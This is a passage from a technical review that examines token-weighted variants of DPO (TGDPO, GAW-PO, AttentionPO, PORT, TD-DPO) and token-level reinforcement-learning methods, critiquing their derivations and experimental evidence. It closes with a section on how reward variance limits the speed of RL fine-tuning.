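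where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β f(r̂) ℓ + β f(r̂) log Z(s).

Adding this up over the tokens of each response gives two total rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model needs their difference. Write φ for the part of the difference that contains the log-ratios ℓ, and δ for the part that contains the log Z(s) terms. The probability that the chosen response wins is then σ(φ + δ). Zhu and colleagues drop δ, which leaves the TGDPO loss for one pair:

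L = −log σ(φ), where φ = Σ_chosen β f⁺(r̂) ℓ − Σ_rejected β f⁻(r̂) ℓ.

The functions f⁺ and f⁻ set the weights in the chosen and the rejected response. If both are always 1, the loss is the DPO loss.

### The dropped offset

In DPO the normalising term cancels exactly, because both responses answer the same prompt. TGDPO has a normalising term for every context, and the contexts differ as soon as the two responses do. The offset δ is therefore usually not zero, and nobody can compute it, because Z(s) depends on the unknown true reward.

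Zhu and colleagues justify dropping the offset δ with a theorem. Since σ is an increasing function and δ does not depend on the policy in training, the policy with the higher φ also has the higher φ + δ. This is correct for one pair, but training minimises an average over many pairs. A policy often has to do worse on one pair to do better on another, and the offsets change that trade-off.

For example, suppose a single parameter θ controls two pairs, with φ = θ for the first and φ = −θ for the second. Without offsets, the total loss is −log σ(θ) − log σ(−θ), which is lowest at θ = 0. Giving the first pair an offset of 2 changes the total to −log σ(θ + 2) − log σ(−θ) and moves the minimum to θ = −1. Both gradients keep their direction, but the offset changes the size of the first, so they balance at a different point. The theorem would extend to the whole dataset if one policy gave every pair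 its highest possible φ, but real preference data contain conflicts.

Zhu and colleagues use the same theorem to argue that their framework includes SimPO and R-DPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for response length. In both cases they add the variant's extra term to φ and note that it does not move the maximum. This argument would imply that the extra terms do not affect what the model learns, but R-DPO includes its length term for that purpose. SimPO's extra constant also matters in practice. Zhu and colleagues tuned it by grid search and settled on values between 0.5 and 3.0, depending on the model.

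The exact solution above assumes a single weight function f, so using two creates another gap. With f⁺ for chosen responses and f⁻ for rejected ones, the same policy would have to be optimal for two different problems, even at the first token, where both responses have the same context.

Other work on token weights makes more modest claims. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, point out that the normalising terms generally do not cancel when each token has its own coefficient, and call their own loss an approximation. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) derives only a near-optimal policy and bounds its error. An approximate loss can still train good models, so the case for TGDPO depends on its experiments.

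### Weights from an earlier DPO run

The framework accepts any token score with a positive f. For comparison, *GAW-PO* (2026) weights rejected tokens by how far their gradients conflict with preferred updates. Zhu and colleagues take r̂ from a policy that they have already trained with DPO:

r̂ = β₀ · log( π_DPO(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ),

where β₀ is the coefficient of that earlier run. The weights are

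f⁺ = 1 + αr̂ for a token in the chosen response, and f⁻ = 1 − αr̂ for a token in the rejected response.

A token has a positive r̂ if the earlier run made it more likely. TGDPO then raises it faster in a chosen response and lowers it more slowly in a rejected one. A negative r̂ does the opposite. Some worked values:

| r̂ | α | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
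| 0.4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

At α = 0.5, the token counts 1.5 times as much in a chosen response as in a rejected one, and at α = 2 it counts 9 times as much.

The last row breaks the method's assumption that f is positive. With a weight of −0.2, the loss falls when the policy makes that rejected token *more* likely. In a chosen response, the loss falls as a token becomes less likely if its r̂ is below −0.5. To keep every weight positive, r̂ must stay between −1/α and 1/α, which is ±0.5 at α = 2 and ±2 at α = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues note that the assumption holds if α is small enough, but they do not report the range of r̂ in their runs.

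At β₀ = 0.1, an r̂ of 0.5 means that the earlier run raised the token's log-probability by 5 nats, making it about 150 times as likely. This is possible for a token that the reference model rarely produces. The main run on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 used β₀ = 0.1 and α = 2, so it may have had a few negative weights.

At β₀ = 0.01, which Zhu and colleagues used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, even an r̂ of 0.4 would require a token's log-probability to rise by 40 nats, so its reference probability would have to be below 10⁻¹⁷. The reference model generated the responses, so they would almost never contain such a token. Most weights in these runs must therefore have been very close to 1. By comparison, the policies that moved farthest in Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep averaged about 1 nat per token. A log-ratio of 1 nat gives r̂ = 0.01, which at α = 0.5 produces weights of 1.005 and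 0.995.

Weights so close to 1 may seem too weak to matter, but their effects can add up. Putting the formulas for f⁺ and f⁻ into φ and collecting terms gives

φ = β · ( Δ + α Σ r̂ℓ ),

where Δ is the ordinary preference margin and the sum runs over the tokens of *both* responses. The extra sum grows when the new policy moves each token in the same direction as the earlier DPO policy did. TGDPO is therefore DPO with an added reward for following the earlier run, token by token. In Δ, rises and falls in log-probability largely cancel. In the extra sum, every token on which the two policies agree adds a positive amount, so hundreds of small terms can make a noticeable total.

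Zhu and colleagues write that a chosen token with a weight below 1 progressively loses probability. The loss alone does not have this effect, because a positive weight below 1 still pushes the token's probability up, only less strongly.

The weights also have the same two roles as β. In the loss, a larger weight gives a token a larger share of each update. In the exact solution, the weight divides the reward, so for a given true reward a larger weight keeps the token closer to the reference. The data contain only judgments of whole responses, so they do not determine how to divide the movement among tokens. In a real run, the effect on update size probably matters more than the effect on the exact solution.

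### Results against DPO and SimPO

Zhu and colleagues tested TGDPO on three chat models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Each model generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model called ArmoRM ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses became the preference pair. They made a second dataset for the largest model, using PairRM as the ranker instead. All runs used AdamW, batches of 128 pairs and one pass through the data, with settings chosen by grid search. The table gives win rates in per cent, with DPO first and TGDPO second.

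| Model and ranker | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 43.9 | 30.4 / 34.3 | 37.5 / 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 42.5 | 36.2 / 40.5 | 46.3 / 45.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 35.8 | 23.2 / 25.4 | 29.4 / 36.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 43.0 | 26.4 / 30.7 | 43.1 / 46.9 |

TGDPO did better than DPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is MT-Bench for the 8-billion-parameter model with ArmoRM, where DPO had a higher win rate and a higher average score, 8.2 against 7.9 out of 10. SimPO had a lower win rate than DPO in all twelve.

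Some of these gaps are too small to be strong evidence. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a difference of 1.3 points could come from one or two of them. On Arena-Hard, *AdaDPO* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.7 points, so two scores need to be roughly 2.5 points apart before the difference is clear. Three of TGDPO's four gains on Arena-Hard are that large, but the gain of 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 is not. Zhu and colleagues report one score for each method and no repeated runs.

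The choice of judge adds more uncertainty, because an Arena-Hard ranking can depend heavily on it. Zhu and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o for both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. *LSC-DPO* (2026) rescored the published models from the SimPO study on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-tuned model scored below the supervised fine-tuned baseline, although they had all beaten it on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. TGDPO was not among the models rescored.

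Response length matters less for the comparison with DPO. Zhao and colleagues report length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model with ArmoRM. TGDPO kept its lead over DPO, with 40.1% to 38.2%, but SimPO, the weakest of the three before the correction, came first with 41.2%.

The source of r̂ had little effect in one experiment and possibly a large effect in another. On Llama 3 8B with PairRM, Zhu and colleagues took r̂ from two DPO policies, one trained at β₀ = 0.01 and a weaker one trained at β₀ = 0.1. TGDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 43.9% with the first and 42.8% with the second, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 34.3% with both. The weaker policy's own win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 34.8%, so TGDPO did more than reproduce that policy's performance.

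The other experiment started from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which had a 5.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DPO raised this to 9.9% and SimPO to 16.4%. TGDPO reached 12.8% with token rewards from the DPO policy and 26.9% with token rewards from the SimPO policy. The two TGDPO runs also differed in β (0.1 and 0.01) and α (0.2 and 1.2), so the token rewards may not account for the whole gap.

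Zhao and colleagues partly tested whether fixed token weights help. They computed weights once, after about 4% of training, scaled them to average 1 within each response and kept them fixed. Across the same four combinations of model and ranker, this improved on DPO by 0.4 to 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 1.7 to 6.2 points for TGDPO. Weights from so early in a run are noisy, which may explain the difference. TGDPO takes its weights from a finished run and does not scale them to average 1.

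### Training until the loss converges

The strongest claim for TGDPO concerns over-optimisation. In a comparison with TGDPO on Llama 3 8B with PairRM, DPO and SimPO had lost all their gains or more by the time the loss converged. The starting model's win rates were 30.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 21.4% on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, default | AlpacaEval 2, converged | Arena-Hard, default | Arena-Hard, converged |
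|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.7% | 30.4% | 17.9% |
| SimPO | 39.8% | 4.6% | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO | 43.9% | 43.9% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

The table shows no drop for TGDPO because both sets of its figures come from the same run. Zhu and colleagues judged that its loss had converged at the default settings, so they did not train it further. For DPO and SimPO, they moved away from the tuned settings until the loss converged, but they do not say which settings they used. The table therefore shows that TGDPO's loss can level off while the policy is still good, but not that the policy would stay good under the additional training that ruined the other two.

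The difference in β may explain why TGDPO's loss levels off sooner. The tuned DPO run used β = 0.01 and TGDPO used β = 0.1, both with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Zhu and colleagues remark that the best settings for DPO barely reduce its loss, which is expected at such a small β. If the converged DPO run kept β at 0.01, it needed a margin ten times as large as at β = 0.1 to reach the same loss, and the damage may come from that extra margin.

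The token weights make the losses even harder to compare. Suppose that both responses in a pair have 400 tokens, that the earlier DPO run (at β₀ = 0.01) moved every token's log-probability up or down by 1 nat, and that the current policy has made exactly the same moves. Let the margin Δ be 20. Every r̂ is then 0.01 or −0.01, the products r̂ℓ are all 0.01, and their sum over 800 tokens is 8. This one policy has four different losses:

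| Loss function | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| TGDPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| TGDPO, β = 0.1, α = 2 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

So a TGDPO curve can fall faster than a DPO curve, and a curve with a large α can fall faster than one with a small α, even when the policy moves and improves equally fast in both cases.

The change in β does not explain why TGDPO's responses are better. Zhu and colleagues also trained DPO at β = 0.1, the value TGDPO used, and this policy won only 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.7% on Arena-Hard. TGDPO's lead over it is 9.1 and 7.6 points, much larger than its lead over the tuned DPO run. This is the paper's closest baseline to one with a matched step size, but the match is uncertain because the paper does not give the run's learning rate. If it was also 7 × 10⁻⁷, AdamW would have made the first updates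 of both methods about the same size, and the token weights would be the likely cause of the gain. Such a large effect is surprising for weights so close to 1. A run with the r̂ values shuffled among tokens would help explain it, but Zhu and colleagues did not include one.

### What a larger α buys

Zhu and colleagues tested whether α controls convergence speed by training TGDPO with three values of α on the same data and evaluating each policy after its loss had converged. With about 60,000 pairs in batches of 128, one pass through the data takes about 470 steps.

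| α | Checkpoint | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | End of the pass (about step 470) | 43.9% | 34.3% |
| 1 | Step 60 | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| 2 | Step 50 | 43.3% | 34.3% |

The win rates differ by at most 1.4 points, which is good evidence that TGDPO can produce a strong policy in about a ninth of a pass. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a user can raise α and stop early without losing quality.

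It is less clear that a larger α caused the speed-up. The table has only one checkpoint for each value of α, so it does not show how good the policy with α = 0.5 was at step 50. That policy might have been just as good by then, in which case a larger α would have changed little except the loss curve. There is some evidence for this in the step counts, since raising α from 0.5 to 1 apparently saved about 410 steps, while raising it from 1 to 2 saved only 10. The checkpoint for α = 0.5 may mark the end of the standard run rather than the point where its loss levelled off.

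The table also does not show what happens to the policy with α = 2 after step 50. If its quality fell during the rest of the pass, a larger α would make over-optimisation start earlier, and stopping early would be needed to preserve quality as well as to save compute. The main run on Llama 3.2 3B is some evidence against this, since it used α = 2 for a full pass and still beat DPO by 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. However, that run used a different model and β₀, and Zhu and colleagues give no earlier checkpoints for it.

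KL divergence would help to settle these questions, but the paper doesn't report it for any policy, either in the main text or in the appendices. AdamW limits how far each parameter can move in one step, and at step 50 the learning rate had only just finished its warm-up, which takes the first 10% of a standard run. The policy with α = 2 had therefore probably moved much less than one trained for a full pass. If it reached the same quality at a smaller KL divergence, TGDPO would be gaining more quality per unit of divergence, which is a more important advantage than a fast-falling loss. If the divergences were similar, the larger α would only have moved the policy the same distance in fewer steps.

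### The cost of the earlier run

The saving in steps doesn't count the DPO run that supplies r̂. Zhao and colleagues list this "teacher training" as the extra computation TGDPO requires. They timed one pass of standard DPO on Llama 3.2 3B at 97 minutes. A ninth of a pass at the same speed adds about 10 minutes, so even the fastest version of TGDPO would take about 107 minutes in total, slightly longer than DPO alone. With a full pass of TGDPO, the total would be at least 194 minutes. TGDPO also needs the earlier policy's probability for every token in the data, but each pair has to be evaluated only once because r̂ stays fixed.

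TGDPO takes little extra work for someone who already has a DPO policy. That policy may not need careful tuning, since TGDPO did almost as well with token rewards from the weaker DPO run. However, α must be tuned separately, because its best value ranged from 0.2 to 2 across the four main settings. Even for the same model, Llama 3 8B, the best value was 0.5 on the PairRM dataset and 0.2 on the ArmoRM dataset.

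## Other ways of weighting tokens

TGDPO is one of many methods that give some tokens more influence than others. There is evidence that most of these methods produce better responses than DPO, but token weights can change both how the training signal is divided among tokens and its total strength. Changing the total strength has much the same effect as changing β. To show that an improvement comes from the choice of tokens, a study therefore needs a comparison that holds the total strength fixed, and few studies include one.

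### Amplifying and damping

Most of these methods use the same form of loss as TGDPO, −log σ(φ), where φ is β times the weighted log-ratios of the chosen tokens minus those of the rejected ones. They differ in how they set each token's weight w. Compared with DPO, a weight above 1 amplifies a token's effect on the loss, a weight below 1 reduces it, and a weight of 0 removes the token from the loss.

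An early example is *TIS-DPO* (2024), which compares two auxiliary models, π⁺ biased towards good tokens and π⁻ towards bad ones. Each token's weight is k · exp(μ · log(π⁺/π⁻)), where k and μ are scaling factors. The log-ratio is kept within fixed limits to prevent extreme values. Later methods derive weights from other information. *GAW-PO* compares gradients, and *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* introduces AttentionPO, which uses the model's attention. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by probability, and *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of the two responses.

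| Method | Weights in the chosen response | Weights in the rejected response | Total weight compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Lower |
| AttentionPO | Average 1, largest roughly 30 | Average 1, largest roughly 30 | Same |
| PORT | 1.1 to 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.0 | Higher |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 2 on differing tokens, 0.5 on shared ones | Depends on the pair |

Damping a rejected token can strengthen the push on it later in training. The push is proportional to β · w · σ(−φ), and the weights also change φ. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response has kept its reference probability, and the log-probability of the rejected response has fallen by 50 nats. Under DPO, φ is 5 and the push is 0.00067. If every rejected token has weight 0.5, φ is 2.5 and the push is 0.0038, almost six times as large. Like a smaller β, damping weakens the first updates but delays saturation. *GAW-PO*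 argues that its method never penalises a rejected token more than DPO does, which is true at the start of training but not necessarily later.

### GAW-PO: damping the rejected response

A rejected response often contains correct steps, and DPO pushes these down along with the mistakes. GAW-PO tries to spare them. For each rejected token, it computes the gradient that would make the token more likely. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with two others: the gradient that favours the chosen response in the same pair, and the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score s, and the weight is

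w = σ( −s/m ),

where m is the largest absolute score in the response. A high score means that lowering the token would undo some of what the chosen responses teach, so the token gets a low weight. Since s/m lies between −1 and 1, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

*GAW-PO* tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with about 209,000 preference pairs. The method averaged 42.0 on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, compared with 41.0 for DPO, 41.3 for TIS-DPO and 39.9 for the starting model. However, GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶. In a separate sweep over β, both methods used 10⁻⁵ and performed similarly at larger values of β, including the 0.1 used for the scores above. The learning rate may therefore explain much of the one-point gain over DPO.

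In the β sweep, DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at β = 0.002. GAW-PO did best at β = 0.002, with a score above DPO's best. Three further runs at that β help explain why. One gave every rejected token the average GAW-PO weight, one drew the weights at random, and one replaced the dataset-wide average gradient with separate averages for two clusters of chosen responses.

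| Weights on rejected tokens, β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| GAW-PO with two clusters | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Uniform damping was enough to prevent the collapse, even though it uses no information about individual tokens. A likely reason is that DPO's loss does not change when both responses become less likely by the same amount, so the chosen response can lose probability while the loss falls. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected side, an equal drop in both likelihoods raises the loss.

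Choosing the tokens by gradient added another 2.1 points. Three coding benchmarks account for about four fifths of that gain, and HumanEval+ alone for more than half. Using two clusters lowered the HumanEval+ score by just as much, so the score may be sensitive to small changes in the weights. The evidence for damping is stronger than the evidence for choosing tokens by gradient.

The results include only final benchmark scores, without KL divergences or intermediate checkpoints. At β = 0.002, GAW-PO's policy may have moved as far from the reference as DPO's and still performed well, or it may have stayed closer to the reference. Only the first case would show that the method resists over-optimisation at a given divergence. Computing the weights takes about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the same weights can be reused for every run on the same data.

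### AttentionPO: the same total, unevenly spread

AttentionPO asks the reference model which of the two responses is better, without revealing the label. It records how much attention the final layer pays to each response token when the model produces its one-token verdict, and averages the result over both orders of presentation. The weight is

w = |y| · a,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and a is the token's share of the attention within it. The shares add up to 1, so the weights average 1. The first token gets a weight of exactly 1, because language models attend heavily to it regardless of its content.

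The weights vary far more than TGDPO's. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, the largest attention share in a chosen response averages 0.09, and the responses average 357 tokens, which implies a largest weight of roughly 30. The most heavily weighted tokens include "Yes", "No", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". Although the total weight is the same as in DPO, weights this uneven would make the combined gradient four or five times as large as DPO's if the gradients of different tokens pointed in unrelated directions. AdamW would remove much of that difference in step size.

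*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* compared AttentionPO with 12 other methods on two versions of Llama 3 8B, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. AttentionPO had the best average rank on both versions, but it beat DPO on only five of eight measures. The table shows win rates in per cent, with AlpacaEval corrected for response length.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Start | DPO | AttentionPO |
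|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | AlpacaEval | 33.6 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 37.6 | 54.0 | 52.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuned only | AlpacaEval | 9.2 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuned only | Arena-Hard | 9.9 | 38.5 | 49.7 |

Such uneven weights may not be necessary. In another experiment, the Instruct model rated the importance of each part of a response from 1 to 5, and these ratings replaced the attention. The resulting policy won 58.0% on AlpacaEval and 61.4% on Arena-Hard, where it scored well above AttentionPO. That run used about 10,000 pairs and up to five passes, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

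The paper also argues that the weights guard against over-optimisation. In its version of the KL-regularised objective, each token's KL penalty is multiplied by its weight, so the most important tokens, which have the most reward to exploit, stay closest to the reference model. But the same weight in the loss also gives those tokens larger updates, as the paper's gradient analysis shows. The main results are final win rates and judge scores, which cannot establish which effect is stronger.

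### PORT: reweighting against wrong labels

PORT is designed for datasets in which some preference labels are wrong. At each position, it takes the chosen and rejected tokens and ranks their probabilities under the current policy among all the tokens in the batch. Writing F⁺ and F⁻ for the two ranks, as fractions between 0 and 1, the weight is

w = γ · exp( ρ(F⁺ − F⁻) ),

where γ and ρ are constants, and both tokens at that position receive the same weight. If the policy already finds the rejected token much more likely than the chosen one, PORT treats this as a sign of a wrong label and reduces the weight.

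Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive an ideal weight by minimising an upper bound on the error that wrong labels introduce into the gradient. That weight depends on quantities that are unknown or take a lot of computation, so they substitute the difference in ranks, which has a correlation of 0.45 with the target gradient measure. The derivation also requires the weights to average 1, but they drop this condition in the practical formula. At their chosen settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights range from 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT amplifies even the tokens it treats as less reliable, though by less than the others.

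They tested the method on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, after flipping 30% of the labels. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward, and GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. SamS, the strongest competing method, selects whole preference pairs instead of weighting tokens.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, gold reward | Llama 2 7B, win rate | Qwen3-4B, gold reward | Qwen3-4B, win rate |
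|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8% | 2.18 | 46.3% |
| SamS | 3.68 | 64.8% | 2.84 | 53.8% |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6% | 2.98 | 53.6% |

PORT is clearly better than DPO here and about level with SamS on Qwen3-4B, but the comparison with DPO does not hold the total weight fixed. Every DPO-based method used β = 0.1, and PORT's average weight of about 1.5 makes its effective β about 0.15. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report no DPO run at that value. They chose γ and ρ by the size of the policy's log-probability margin on correctly labelled held-out pairs. At ρ = 0.3, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased this margin from 0.09 to 0.31, while changing ρ at a fixed γ altered it by at most about 17%, so the total strength mattered much more for this measure than the differences between tokens.

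PORT's advantage on safety is also hard to interpret. When models were trained on harmlessness data with 30% of the labels flipped, a classifier rated 55% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 42% for DPO and 53% for SamS. The test used 100 prompts, so PORT's lead over SamS is two responses. The paper's example of a harmless PORT response is a rambling account of Mother's Day in reply to a question about pushing a sister into a river. A policy can therefore raise its safety score by failing to answer the question.

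Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured convergence speed by tracking the loss of a 0.5-billion-parameter model over 30 steps. Under DPO, the loss fell at almost the same rate for all pairs, whereas under PORT it fell much faster for pairs in which the starting model already clearly favoured the correct response. This shows that the weights shift learning between pairs, but the losses are not on the same scale and the paper reports no KL divergence. The gold reward could show over-optimisation, but the paper gives only its final value.

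### Spending KL divergence on the right tokens

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this to argue for token weights. If some tokens have no effect on the reward, changing the policy at those tokens adds divergence without raising the reward. Under a fixed KL budget, a method that changes the policy only at important tokens can therefore reach a higher reward. This is the opposite of the AttentionPO argument for keeping the policy closest to the reference at important tokens.

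The argument is sound for a fixed budget, but DPO does not impose one. A low-weighted token's probability can also still change, because all tokens share the model's parameters and an update for one can affect the others. In the AttentionPO comparison, this paper's method had a win rate of only 35.4% on AlpacaEval with the Instruct model, far below DPO. In the *GAW-PO* comparison it scored 40.9, about the same as DPO, though that run omitted one of the method's loss terms.

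Lai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that weighting tokens can reduce unwanted changes in their probabilities. They trained models for conversations with autistic children, where a model should not affirm a child's wrong answer. The two responses in each pair differed by as few edits as possible. In the rejected response, TD-DPO doubled the weight of the tokens that differed and halved the weight of the shared ones. In reference answers, DPO and TD-DPO changed the log-probabilities of the differing tokens by similar amounts, but DPO changed those of the shared tokens more.

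With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an expert judged 92.9% of TD-DPO's responses free of the fault, compared with 87.9% of DPO's. TD-DPO's responses averaged 7.8 tokens and 0.3% of their four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 17.8 tokens and 4.1% for DPO. So TD-DPO learned the intended behaviour at least as well, with less damage to the rest of the text. But the test had only 182 cases, and the responses in most preference pairs differ by more than a small edit. The change in log-probability on reference answers is also not a KL divergence.

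Other methods select a few tokens and ignore the rest. ConfPO, one of Lai and colleagues' baselines, trains only on tokens that the policy predicts with low confidence. Training on fewer tokens did less damage, but the model also learned less. Its responses were almost as short and free of repetition as those of the supervised fine-tuned model, but only 69.8% avoided the fault. Lai and colleagues note that only about 60% of low-confidence tokens overlapped with the faulty ones.

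Another approach leaves the weights at 1 and adds a KL term for each token. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced this method, TDPO, which uses the forward KL divergence, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference policy rather than the trained policy. The paper evaluated policies every 100 steps and plotted average reward against KL divergence. Both versions of TDPO obtained more reward than DPO at a given divergence, and the version with an adjustable KL coefficient did best. A larger coefficient controlled the divergence more tightly but also affected the speed and difficulty of optimisation.

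This is better evidence on efficiency than a final win rate, but it has not led to consistently better models. In Zhu and colleagues' TGDPO study, TDPO scored within one point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four main settings. In the AttentionPO comparison, TDPO had a 37.7% win rate on AlpacaEval with the Instruct model, compared with 49.0% for DPO. DPO's settings came from an earlier search but TDPO's did not, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

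### Token rewards in reinforcement learning

PPO normally receives one score for a whole response, and rewards for individual tokens could make it easier to assign credit. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proposes reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which first trains a DPO policy and then uses that policy's implicit reward for each token in PPO. The paper proves that RTO is sample-efficient in theory and reports that the practical version clearly improves on its baselines.

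Token rewards of this kind can change the speed of convergence without changing the optimum. The implicit rewards of the tokens add up to the implicit reward of the whole response, so giving them one at a time produces the same total as giving them all at the end. The KL-regularised objective is therefore the same, and only the timing of the feedback differs. Weights in the DPO loss do not have this property, because they change the loss itself.

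The optimum can still be a bad one. If the DPO policy had coefficient β₀, its implicit rewards are the only rewards, and PPO uses a KL coefficient β, the exact solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · ( π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(β₀/β) / Z(x).

At β = β₀, this is the DPO policy. At β = β₀/2, the exponent is 2, so a response ten times as likely under DPO as under the reference becomes a hundred times as likely before rescaling. PPO would then amplify any mistake the DPO policy had learned.

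Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, measured both speed and KL divergence for another token-level method, KLQ. It learns an action value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward, minus KL penalties, after choosing token a in context s. The method writes this value as

Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s),

where V(s) is a learned estimate of the value of the context. Training brings Q closer to the returns that the policy's own responses earn, and this automatically changes the policy because π appears in the formula. To pass the final reward back to earlier tokens, KLQ combines observed rewards with its own estimates of future value.

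Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models with KLQ and PPO on summarisation and dialogue, using 75,000 sampled responses per run. The two methods reached similar rewards at a similar pace, with KLQ sometimes slightly behind on dialogue. Across a range of KL coefficients, their final trade-offs between reward and KL divergence were also similar, apart from differences that Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to noise. The settings came from a PPO implementation, so KLQ might do better with further tuning.

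These measurements use the proxy reward, so the trade-off curve cannot show over-optimisation. When GPT-4o mini judged the responses instead, it preferred KLQ's to PPO's at every KL coefficient tested. If this result holds, two policies with similar proxy rewards and KL divergences can still differ in quality. But the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, and the confidence intervals are wide.

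## How the spread of rewards sets the speed of reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the strength of the training signal depends on the spread of the reward model's scores across the responses the policy is likely to produce. *Reward variance* measures this spread as the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward on the same prompt. When the variance is low, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

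There is good evidence that a wider spread of rewards speeds up gains in proxy reward, but weaker evidence that it speeds up gains in gold reward. Most ways of widening the spread also change the policy that training approaches.

### Why similar scores give a small gradient

For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄ ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where r̄ is the policy's mean reward on that prompt and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response y more likely. Each response therefore pushes the parameters in proportion to the distance between its score and the mean. If all likely responses have nearly the same score, every push is weak.

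Given a prompt with two possible responses whose rewards differ by g, a policy picks the better one with probability p. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the better response, the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p)g and the reward variance is p(1 − p)g².

| Probability of better response | Reward gap | Reward variance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
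| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the policy could still gain almost all of the available reward, yet its gradient is 250 times smaller than in the first row. The reward variance can be low because the reward model scores the responses almost equally or because the policy almost never produces the good one.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For rewards between −1 and 1, the size of a prompt's gradient is at most

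6 · L · J · (reward variance)^(1/3),

where L is the maximum response length and J limits how strongly the parameters affect the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. The exponent comes from splitting the responses into two groups. Responses with rewards within a distance c of the mean contribute at most 2LJc. The others are rare, because Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to the variance divided by c², so they contribute at most 4LJ times that ratio. Setting c to the cube root of the variance gives the bound.

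The same problem affects PPO. The Adam optimiser does not solve it, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and a low-variance prompt still contributes almost nothing to it. By contrast, the first DPO gradient has size β/2 for every pair, because the labels don't include scores.

Three of the seven datasets that Razin and colleagues examined contained many prompts with low rewards and almost no reward variance. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not adequately fix this. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning worked better, because it can teach the policy to produce good responses that it would otherwise almost never sample. On some datasets, supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

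### A lower bound on training time

A small initial gradient would matter little if it grew quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that it cannot. Let V be the reward variance of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time t needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by γ satisfies

t ≥ C / ( 8 L² J² · V^(1/3) ),

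where C is the smaller of 1 − exp(−γ/9) and 1 − exp(−7/(3β)), and J is now the largest value reached during that time. The reward on the left-hand side can be the proxy or the gold reward, but V always refers to the reward used for training.

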